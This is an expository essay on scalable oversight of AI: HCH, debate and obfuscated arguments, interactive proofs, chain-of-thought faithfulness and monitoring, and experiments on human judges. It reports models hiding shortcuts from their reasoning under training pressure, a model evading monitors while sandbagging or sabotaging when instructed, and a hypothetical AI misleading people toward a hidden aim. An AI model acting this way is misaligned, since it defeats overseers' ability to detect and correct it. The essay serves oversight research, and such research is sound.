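When no quick experiment can settle an AI's claim, people have to judge the AI's argument for it. If the argument is too long for one person to read, they can divide it among themselves. A thousand people could read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in three and a half weeks if each read an equal share at 30 seconds a line. That would work because the proof already consists of small formal steps. An argument that a drug is safe isn't already divided this way, so someone has to decide how to split it and how to combine the answers. Researchers use the term "factored cognition" for solving a large problem by splitting it into small questions that people answer separately.

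### A tree of people with an hour each

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took the idea to its limit in a thought experiment called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person named Hugh has to answer a hard question and can put smaller questions to a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine himself. Each smaller question therefore goes, in effect, to a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes this as an infinite tree of people in boxes who pass questions down and answers back up.

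If each person works for an hour and consults ten others, a tree with seven levels contains 1,111,111 people, who together do about 556 years of full-time work. Everyone on a level works at the same time, so the answer could arrive within seven hours. HCH replaces one reader's unlimited time with short stretches of work by many people, much as Turing's worker can stop, forget everything and resume from a written note.

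Some tasks are easier to split than they seem. Someone with a hard math problem can ask one helper to suggest approaches and ask others to try each one. The first helper can in turn ask others to examine particular features of the problem and say whether they have solved anything similar.

Other tasks require knowledge that takes years to acquire. If Hugh doesn't know calculus, it is hard to see how copies of him with an hour each could design a rocket. Christiano's later version of HCH lets the people talk to one another directly and share a memory, so that together they can run any Turing machine's program. Zhu compares the people in this version to ants in a colony. But people who ran an AI's program one operation at a time would get the AI's answers without understanding them, like the students in Mickevich's stadium.

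Zhu expects more than this, arguing that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. As an example, Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. If someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and the same ratio holds from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120, then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in two billion years (2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100). A tree of fourteen levels would supply that much work. But each ratio assumes that enough time makes up for a difference in ability, which is the point in dispute.

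HCH is imaginary, but developers could try to approximate it. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, researcher Beth Barnes described training a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, then letting the person hand subtasks to that model. A second model would learn to imitate the person and the first model working together, which would give it the abilities of a tree with one more level. Developers would repeat this many times.

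Splitting the work also creates new ways to fail. Zhu imagines one group that decides to increase YouTube's revenue by increasing views, and another that increases views by counting each one three times. Both groups do what they were asked, but neither notices that the new count doesn't increase revenue.

### Ought's test with film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by the research organisation Ought (2020), reports an experiment that tested a small part of this idea with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

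Each judge assessed a single step, such as how likely a smaller claim was given the quotations for and against it, without reading the review. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements.

People who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. With two levels of support and the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 true claims and one false one, but it also rejected 14 true claims. Overall, it classified 69 per cent correctly. Ought chose those settings, which determined how to combine different people's judgements of a step and how high the combined judgement had to be, after seeing the results. Other reasonable choices reduced the accuracy to 59 or 55 per cent, because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

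The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats" to insult people in their twenties. Their age was clear from the full review, but the evidence was scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short quotation could convey it. Another reviewer was glad that a film had spread despite a ban in China. The expert falsely claimed that the reviewer was glad its political statement had spread, when the reviewer actually cared about its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the difference, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations.

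Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One paragraph described a series of small humiliations that a film's heroine suffered. As a whole, it was clearly praise for the film, but no single sentence gave much evidence of the film's quality.

The experiment shows that splitting an argument can remove context that a judge needs, even when one person could read the whole text in ten minutes. Allowing written objections would have fixed the China example, and larger trees might have fixed others. The judges were inexperienced and the arguments had only a few steps, so the experiment doesn't show how well a large, practised organisation would do.

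### Whether HCH could match Ramanujan

A film review loses some of its meaning when people divide it into parts. Zhu raises a harder case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, often without explaining how he found them, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of them correct. Zhu accepts that people can verify such results by breaking them into explicit steps, but sees no reason to think that such steps could reproduce the intuition that led Ramanujan to the results.

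In a famous story, Ramanujan solved a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The task is to find x and n, given that n is between 50 and 500 and the house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. Asked how, he said he had known that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

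In this case other people can fill in the steps:

1. The condition on the two totals simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2.
2. Writing p for 2n + 1 and q for 2x turns this into p² − 2q² = 1.
3. The fraction p/q must therefore be very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 produces all the suitable values: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on.
4. The first three give streets of 1, 8 and 49 houses. The fourth gives n = 288 and x = 204, which is the only answer between 50 and 500.

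The story may be less mysterious than it sounds, because a number theorist would immediately recognise the equation in the second step. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked everything out step by step. But knowing the four steps does not enable anyone to work out what to try on the next unfamiliar problem, and Zhu's doubt is about that ability.

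Christiano answers that HCH does not have to reproduce the intuition. People may rely on an intuition because it works. If Ramanujan's hunches about theorems keep turning out to be right, the people in the tree can examine his record and trust the next hunch. They need more than his record only if the same intuition implies things that nobody can check.

A critic objected that a good record is equally consistent with a source that is always right and one that is right only where people can check. Christiano replied that the second kind would be catastrophic only if it were exploiting people's trust, giving true answers until a false one would gain it more. A record cannot rule that out, so the people in the tree would have to know what was happening inside the source. Christiano thinks they could do this without fully understanding how it works, because they would only need to know whatever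 it knows.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to make that requirement exact and asks whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. Roughly, HCH passes his test against a program if you would always adopt HCH's estimate of anything after learning both HCH's and the program's. For example, if HCH gives a drug a 20 per cent chance of causing harm and the program gives it 90 per cent, your own estimate should be 20 per cent. HCH may use somewhat more computation than the program, but it must pass for every program of limited size, including one that reasons like Ramanujan.

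Christiano's own example shows how hard this could be. A program fills in a large table of numbers to predict whether the stock market will rise. It chooses the numbers that maximise a formula within a set of constraints, then reads its forecast from one entry. The other entries correspond to other facts about the world, but they are unlabelled. People can easily tell from the program's record that its forecasts are good, but it is much harder to work out what the other entries mean and whether to believe them.

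Christiano hopes people could find the meanings by looking for the interpretation that best explains both the constraints and the program's success, but he calls this speculative. An understandable argument for why the program works might be far longer than the program, or might not exist. According to a reply to Zhu's question, taking apart an unfamiliar method could also require new theories, and the work involved might grow much faster than the work of running the method.

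The safest policy would be to reject any reasoning that the tree could not understand within its budget. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with inscrutable physics. People who always refuse such proposals permanently give up whatever they could have gained from them. So Christiano's replies narrow Zhu's objection but don't remove it. People can often use an insight that they cannot reproduce, but then they depend on its track record, which covers only the cases they were able to check.

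### Questioning a prover who may be lying

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. Suppose you cannot tell red from green, and someone claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. You hide the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether you swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the other person can only guess, with a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers you have verified that the balls differ, although you still cannot see the difference.

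This is an interactive proof. The verifier asks unpredictable questions that a liar cannot prepare for, so the proof doesn't have to cover every possible doubt in advance, as a written certificate does. Interactive proofs can also check very long calculations. Suppose an AI claims to have added up 2⁵⁰ numbers, one for every setting of fifty switches. Each switch is set to 0 or 1, and a known polynomial gives the number for each setting.

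1. The AI sends a short formula for how the total depends on the first switch, with the other forty-nine already added up. You check that its values at 0 and 1 sum to the claimed total.
2. You choose a random whole number below a billion, put it in place of the first switch, and ask the AI to justify the formula's value there. That leaves a sum over forty-nine switches.
3. You repeat this until every switch has a random number. Then you calculate the original formula once yourself.

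If the claimed total is wrong, the AI has to send at least one false formula. Two different formulas whose highest power is a cube agree at no more than three points, so a false formula almost always differs from the true one at a randomly chosen number. The chance that a false total goes undetected through all fifty rounds is below one in six million. You have then checked a sum of more than 10¹⁵ numbers with a few hundred small calculations.

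In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and others, proved that this approach covers every question in PSPACE, a class that includes the question of which player can force a win in Hex. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions with interactive proofs. A patient person who flips a coin to generate random numbers could therefore verify a win on a large Hex board without exploring the game. But the prover may need enormous computing power to answer the person's questions, and the exchange consists of formulas evaluated at random numbers, so nobody would learn from it why the first player wins.

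### How a debate narrows a dispute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge AI systems with greater knowledge than their own. Two systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person decides which one wins. Developers would train both systems to win, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

The game of Hex shows why the method is powerful. One system claims that the first player can force a win, and the other denies it. They play, and the judge looks only at the final board. If the first system is right and plays perfectly, it wins against every defence. The judge checks the result of one line of play instead of the 10¹⁵ or more lines that a complete proof might have to cover.

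Debaters can narrow a disagreement about a long calculation by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Suppose two systems agree on the starting point of a calculation with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps but disagree about the result.

1. Both systems state what the calculation has produced after step 524,288.
2. If they agree, the disagreement must arise in the second half. If they disagree, it arises in the first half.
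3. They do the same with the half in dispute, which leaves 262,144 steps, then 131,072, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds only one step remains. The systems agree on what went into it but not on what came out, and the judge carries out that step.

An honest system agrees only to true statements, so the last step starts from a correct value and the judge can calculate that step to see who is right. Checking every step at ten seconds each would take the judge almost a year and a half of full-time work. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a calculation of about a trillion steps takes 40 rounds.

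The judge can read even less if one debater writes out the whole calculation and the other points to a mistake. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge must read. They represent the calculation as a network of simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. With 2²⁰ operations, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed operation and 3 for its two inputs and its output. By applying the same method to the judge's own work, they prove that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. This covers essentially all of PSPACE.

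These theorems depend on strong assumptions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the right reply. They also assume that the question has a definite answer and breaks down into steps the judge can settle. When a step calls for human judgement, theorists usually assume that this judgement is fixed and available on request. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents it as an "oracle", a function that returns 0 or 1 for each question, and studies how debates can consult it as rarely as possible. Ought's judges did not fit this assumption, because they disagreed widely about the same step.

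A judge's rare mistakes matter more in a debate than in ordinary checking, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards them. If a judge would misjudge one step in 10,000, a calculation of 2²⁰ steps contains about 105 places where a lie could succeed, and the dishonest debater needs only one that changes the final result. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show that a few errors by the judge during training can cause a large error in what a system learns, and that in some cases adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge. How well real people judge debates has to be tested in experiments, such as those of Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

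### Flawed arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

The most serious known problem with debate arises when the debaters' abilities are limited, even if the judge is perfect. In tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. *Debate update* (2020) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They had fixed several other weaknesses in debate but had no remedy for this one.

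A calculation can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal that its factors are 83 and 97. A computer can apply the same test to a 600-digit number in moments, even when it cannot feasibly find the factors.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, 999 of these assertions are true. The honest debater knows that one must be false but cannot tell which. If the rules require it to challenge a single range, it will almost certainly choose a true assertion and lose. Questioning the dishonest debater does not help, because it doesn't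 know where the error is either.

In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the remainder. When the argument is that a drug will do no harm over thirty years, the honest debater might have strong grounds for doubting the conclusion but no equally decisive evidence to show. If the judge distrusted any long argument when an opponent insisted that it hid a flaw, a dishonest opponent could defeat correct arguments by making the same complaint.

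The problem, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is that the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation, while the honest debater may have to solve a problem that is too hard for it. This happens when the honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but can't judge all the claims behind it. It doesn't happen in the halving example, because an honest debater that has done the calculation knows every intermediate value.

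### Attempts to repair debate

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which removes the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They proved that an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of work, even if its opponent can do exponentially more, and that the judge needs few human judgements. The result assumes that the honest debater can write out its full reasoning in steps that people could judge.

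That assumption may fail for the reasoning people most need help with. An AI may reach its conclusion in a short series of steps that only another AI could assess. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people could judge may be too long for the AI to produce. If its length grew as the cube of the original, for example, 1,000 steps would become a billion. The debaters would have to use the short version as a guide and expand only the parts in dispute. But this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, since a debater may be unable to tell which part to expand.

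*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes what the honest side has to do in a debate. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true, without looking for the false one. The prover must then choose a smaller claim and argue that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

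In the prime number example, the estimator gives each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor, so it expects one false assertion in total, which is correct. If the prover cannot tell which range contains the factor either, it has no good reason to single out any of the estimates, and the estimator wins without finding the error.

The method has a different weakness when the claim is true. Suppose the number is prime, but an estimator still assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to the assertion about each range. Multiplying these probabilities gives only a 37 per cent chance that all 1,000 assertions are true. To win, the prover would have to show that some range deserves 100 per cent instead of 99.9, a difference that may be too small to settle in a debate. The guarantee for honest provers therefore holds only if the argument is "stable", meaning that slight changes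 in the probabilities of its parts do not change its conclusion.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* requires stability for usefulness but not for safety, because an honest estimator can defeat an incorrect argument even if it is unstable. This is better than requiring stability for safety, since rejecting a true claim usually does less harm than accepting a dangerous false one. But a long chain of reasoning in which every link must hold is not stable in this sense, and nobody has shown that most true claims about medicine or AI safety have stable arguments. If they don't, people would have to do without many of an AI's correct conclusions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 theorem does not solve this problem, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the faulty step.

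### What the judge ends up knowing

Some advocates of debate want it to produce understanding. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes the hope that whenever people rely on a system's answer, someone will fully understand why it is correct by the end of the process. The theorems guarantee much less, because a judge who reads 23 bits of a million-step calculation may know that one operation was wrong but won't know what the rest of the calculation was for.

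The judge of a debate verifies the answer only indirectly, unlike someone who can multiply the factors of 8,051 and confirm the answer without relying on anyone else. The judge checks one step and infers that the others are sound because a capable opponent, trying to win, found nothing better to attack. That inference fails if the two systems share a blind spot or cooperate.

HCH can give a person somewhat more understanding, depending on their place in the tree. The person at the top receives ten answers and has to see how they settle the main question. That understanding is real but shallow, like knowing the outline of the Riemann proof without the theta lifts. People lower down may understand their own parts well. But if the conclusion depends on relations among many parts that no one can usefully separate, as with the fifty variables without a pattern, splitting the question leaves no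 one able to see them together.

A judge who wants to understand an answer can keep asking questions after the dispute is over. The debaters could explain why the disputed step mattered, or describe the strategy of the whole argument, and the judge could test their own understanding on a new case. But this uses up much of the time that debate was designed to save.

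## Whether the reasoning an AI shows is the reasoning it used

In a debate, neither system has to reveal how it reached its answer. Each offers the argument most likely to win, and the judge assesses that argument. People also justify conclusions with reasons they didn't use to reach them. A doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and only afterwards list the symptoms that support the diagnosis. The list can still be a good argument for the diagnosis.

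### When the origin of an argument matters

The origin of an argument matters when a reader has to rely partly on the source's judgement, but not when the reader can check the argument completely, as with the factors of 8,051 or a formal proof in Lean. Suppose an AI recommends one of two drugs and cites twenty studies. If it weighed everything published on both drugs, the twenty studies summarise a larger body of evidence. If it favoured the drug because the user seemed to, and then looked for support, they are a biased selection. Its report could be word for word the same in both cases. A reader with enough time could search for studies the AI left out, but would find it harder to check many small judgements about how much each study should count.

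An AI with a hidden aim could mislead people without writing anything false. If it were trying to keep a security flaw open, it could recommend fixing ten other flaws first and give a true reason for each. Confirming those reasons would not reveal the aim. People would need to know whether the stated reasons produced the advice. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it is the reasoning that produced the advice.

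### How a chain of thought arises

A language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through a series of layers, then adds the token to the text and starts again. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one such step. It can do more by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, much as Turing's worker can resume a calculation from a note. These notes are called the model's chain of thought.

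Developers improve the notes with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this is how the company's models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. If the score depends only on the answer, the training favours notes that help the model reach a good answer, whether or not they describe its reasoning accurately.

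A model's written reasoning is most likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Most people have to write down partial results to multiply two 20-digit numbers, and a model has to do the same when a calculation doesn't fit into one step. But a model may not need to write anything down to favor the user's view, so its written reasoning may not show that tendency.

Chains of thought can still be very revealing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test in which Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, looked for sabotage in records of AI agents' work. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent, Astra caught 54 per cent of the sabotage from the agents' actions alone, and 99 per cent when it could also read their chains of thought.

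### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting an influence and seeing whether the chain mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, with an added hint that points to a different option.
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
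4. Another language model reads each chain and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. A simple keyword search could be misleading, because a chain can mention a hint that had no influence.

If a model switches on 200 questions and acknowledges the hint on 140 of them, it scores 70 per cent.

*Unspoken Hints* (2025) compares correct hints, incorrect hints and no hint. A model that copies a correct hint without mentioning it gets the question right, so anyone who marks only its answers will overestimate what it can work out.

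*Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models from several developers and found unfaithful chains of thought in every model family, though the rates varied widely. Models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The overall score also depended on the grader, so small differences between models' scores mean little. One AI grader rated 69.7 per cent of the chains faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and another model rated 82.6 per cent faithful. The two methods disagreed most about hints that invited the model to be agreeable or consistent, perhaps because it is harder to tell whether a chain has acknowledged them.

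The difference between the chain of thought and the final answer was much larger. Three of the models nearly always acknowledged the hint in the chain of thought but almost never in the answer.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint in its chain | Acknowledged it in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who studied only these models' answers could spend years on them without learning that a hint was involved.

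The hint test can also be too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who hears that the answer is C might reread the question, notice a word they had missed and work out why C is right. An explanation that mentions only the missed word is incomplete, but it describes reasoning the student used.

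*Thought Branches* (2025) separates such cases by resampling. Researchers cut off a chain of thought after a chosen sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and count the final answers. Suppose 30 per cent of the continuations end in C when the cut comes just before a certain sentence, and 70 per cent when it comes just after. That sentence then strongly influenced the answer. If the share instead rises a little with every sentence, the hint is acting as a slight bias throughout. Nobody can rerun a person's thinking from the middle like this, so a patient investigator can learn things about an AI's reasoning that they could not learn about a person's.

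However, researchers know what to look for in a hint test because they planted the hint. Someone reading an AI's advice does not know which influences might be missing from the chain. *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore tests whether a monitor that reads the chain can identify particular facts about a model's behaviour. It scores each monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases caught by the share of good cases cleared. A monitor that gets 90 per cent of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors did better with the chain than with actions alone, and longer chains usually made behaviour easier to detect, which should help readers who have time to read them.

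### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can remove the information such a monitor needs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example with a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

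According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

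The 61 per cent is easy to misread as a fall in the number of shortcuts, but that number could have risen. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 26 per cent more by the end, in line with the features of its solutions. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

If an AI takes a shortcut and leaves it out of its chain of thought, more time and more independent readers will not help people find it there. They can still examine the solution itself, and a programmer might well notice code that recognises the test cases. But people need the chain of thought most when the solution is too difficult for them to judge, which is likely with superhuman AI.

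Training can also make a model's chain of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages the chain to keep as much information as possible about the model's output. In models whose chains had become less informative, through either compression or direct pressure from a monitor, the method substantially restored monitors' ability to predict behaviour. It also helped on three safety benchmarks with models whose chains had not been degraded.

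A chain of thought that predicts a model's output is useful, but it is not necessarily faithful to the reasoning the model used. For example, a model might write that it will recommend a drug because the drug is cheap, and then recommend it. The chain correctly predicted the recommendation, but the price may have had nothing to do with it.

### Gaps in the text and reasoning outside it

A faithful chain of thought can still be hard to follow. Researchers define its legibility in different ways, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). Some ask whether a person can follow it, often using an AI judge in the person's place. Others ask whether a weak verifier can use it to reject bad answers. A chain may read smoothly and still leave out a crucial step that only a strong model could supply. A reader can sometimes fill such a gap with enough work, as students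 do when a textbook omits a step as obvious, but this does not show that the model reasoned the same way.

Other reasoning never becomes text. Researchers use the term "neuralese" for extended reasoning that a model does in internal numbers people cannot read. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) describes the worry that Astra is a step toward this. A model with recurrent depth sends data through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes its next token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

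GPT-6 Astra can nevertheless do a lot without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this by having the model answer immediately and estimating how long a person would need for tasks it gets right half the time. The estimate for Astra is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The figure is rough because Astra scored almost perfectly on ten of the tests, so the estimate also relies on ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, on which Astra is assumed to score zero. Without these, the fitted curve gave two and a half hours. The improvement over GPT-5.5 was also uneven. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 78 per cent of chess puzzles, up from 34 per cent, but only 31 per cent of sudokus, up from 25 per cent.

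Even irrelevant text can help a model. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to competition maths questions, Astra's score rose from 77 per cent to about 89 per cent. The numbers gave no information about the problems, so studying them for clues would be useless, but they seem to have let the network do more calculation.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. In March 2026 OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to do this. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already very good at it, but that nobody knew because the test for it did not exist when the model came out. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled its chain better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring,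 it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

These tests show what Astra can do when asked to hide its reasoning, not that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no evidence of reasoning disguised as unrelated text, and found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety rules. But a reader who finds nothing suspicious in a chain of thought has less reason to be reassured if the model could have left the suspicious part out.

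The trend may continue even without new architectures. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models which predict text better also reason better without a written chain. Reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain. Neither ability is a perfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects chains to become less useful to monitors as models become more intelligent.

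### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also aim for answers that are easy to check, which is a more modest goal than a faithful record of the AI's reasoning. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training three kinds of model together. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that fooled it. The researchers repeated the process so that each verifier had to judge more convincing incorrect solutions than the last.

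The verifiers became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had checked solutions during training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Although developers would not release the sneaky prover, its success shows that the same method can produce wrong answers that persuade people.

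Training one model to be both correct and checkable can leave it less accurate than training it only to be correct, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. A solver, which stays fixed during training, finds the solution, and a translator learns to rewrite it in a form that a verifier can check. The rewritten solutions seemed easier to check, with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers had not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

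With a translator, one model solves the problem and another writes the argument, so the argument is clearly not a record of how the first model solved it. This is harmless in mathematics, where a reader needs only a solution they can check. A translator would not help much with the drug recommendation. It could present the twenty studies more clearly, but the reader still would not know why the solver recommended that drug.

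### Looking for the process inside the network

Researchers can also study the process directly by examining a network's internal numbers. The chess program Leela Chess Zero has a network that can choose a move without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines whether this network considers later moves or relies only on patterns in the current position.

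One of their methods is activation patching. Suppose the best line starts with a knight move, and two moves later a rook lands on h7. Patching would test whether the network takes the rook move into account as follows:

1. Run the network on the position and record how strongly it favours the knight move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position in which the knight move no longer works.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the numbers for h7 at one layer with those from the second run.
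4. See how much less the network now favours the knight move.

A large drop would mean that choosing the knight move depends on information about a square that matters only later. Jenner and colleagues found unusually large effects at the squares where future moves would land, and concluded that some form of look-ahead plays an important part in many tactically complex positions.

Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and it appears to consider several possible lines. How it does so varies greatly with the position.

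These studies explain only part of Leela's computation. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, and they do not know the exact look-ahead algorithm or how it combines with simpler rules of thumb. Their results show that the network uses certain information about the future, but not how it generally chooses a move. Jenner and colleagues also warn against immediately drawing conclusions about language models, since chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

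Finding a mechanism inside a network does not show that the mechanism determined the network's answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles, for which the network seems to compute the right move in its middle layers but then outputs a different one. Learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override look-ahead that is working normally. Someone who discovered only the look-ahead would understand that part of the network correctly but still mispredict the network's move.

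With unlimited time, a person could repeat the patching experiment for every square and layer in as many positions as they liked. Unlike rereading a chain of thought, this would produce new evidence, and that evidence would not depend on what the model wrote. But the result would be an enormous table of effects, and the person would still have to find a pattern in it that they could understand.

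## What experiments show about people judging AI answers

Most people judge an AI's answer without looking inside its network. They read the answer, look things up and perhaps ask questions, and researchers have measured how often they reach the right verdict. These experiments gave people minutes or at most a few hours, so none tests what someone could do with unlimited time, though some give hints about what a little more time adds.

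### Half an hour with the web

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts scored 34 per cent, and that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65 per cent. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25 per cent. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

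The non-experts were answering questions rather than judging an AI, but someone who can't tell which of four answers is right also can't tell whether an AI has picked the right one. The experts' scores suggest that a few years of study help much more than half an hour of searching, although people who choose a doctorate in physics may already have been unusually good at physics.

Developers often test models on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. Rein and colleagues included a question only if most of the non-experts had got it wrong, so a low non-expert score on Diamond results from that selection and is little evidence of people's ability.

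### Supervising a model that knows more

Sandwiching tests whether non-experts can get good answers from a model that does a task better than they do but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model and settle on answers, which researchers then check against the experts' answers.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Sam Bowman and colleagues, describes an early test. Participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long texts under a time limit, while chatting with an AI assistant in any way they liked. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

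*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same data, found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. The longer conversations did not necessarily cause the errors, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. A simple strategy could explain part of the participants' success: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. This can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody spots a mistake by the model, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

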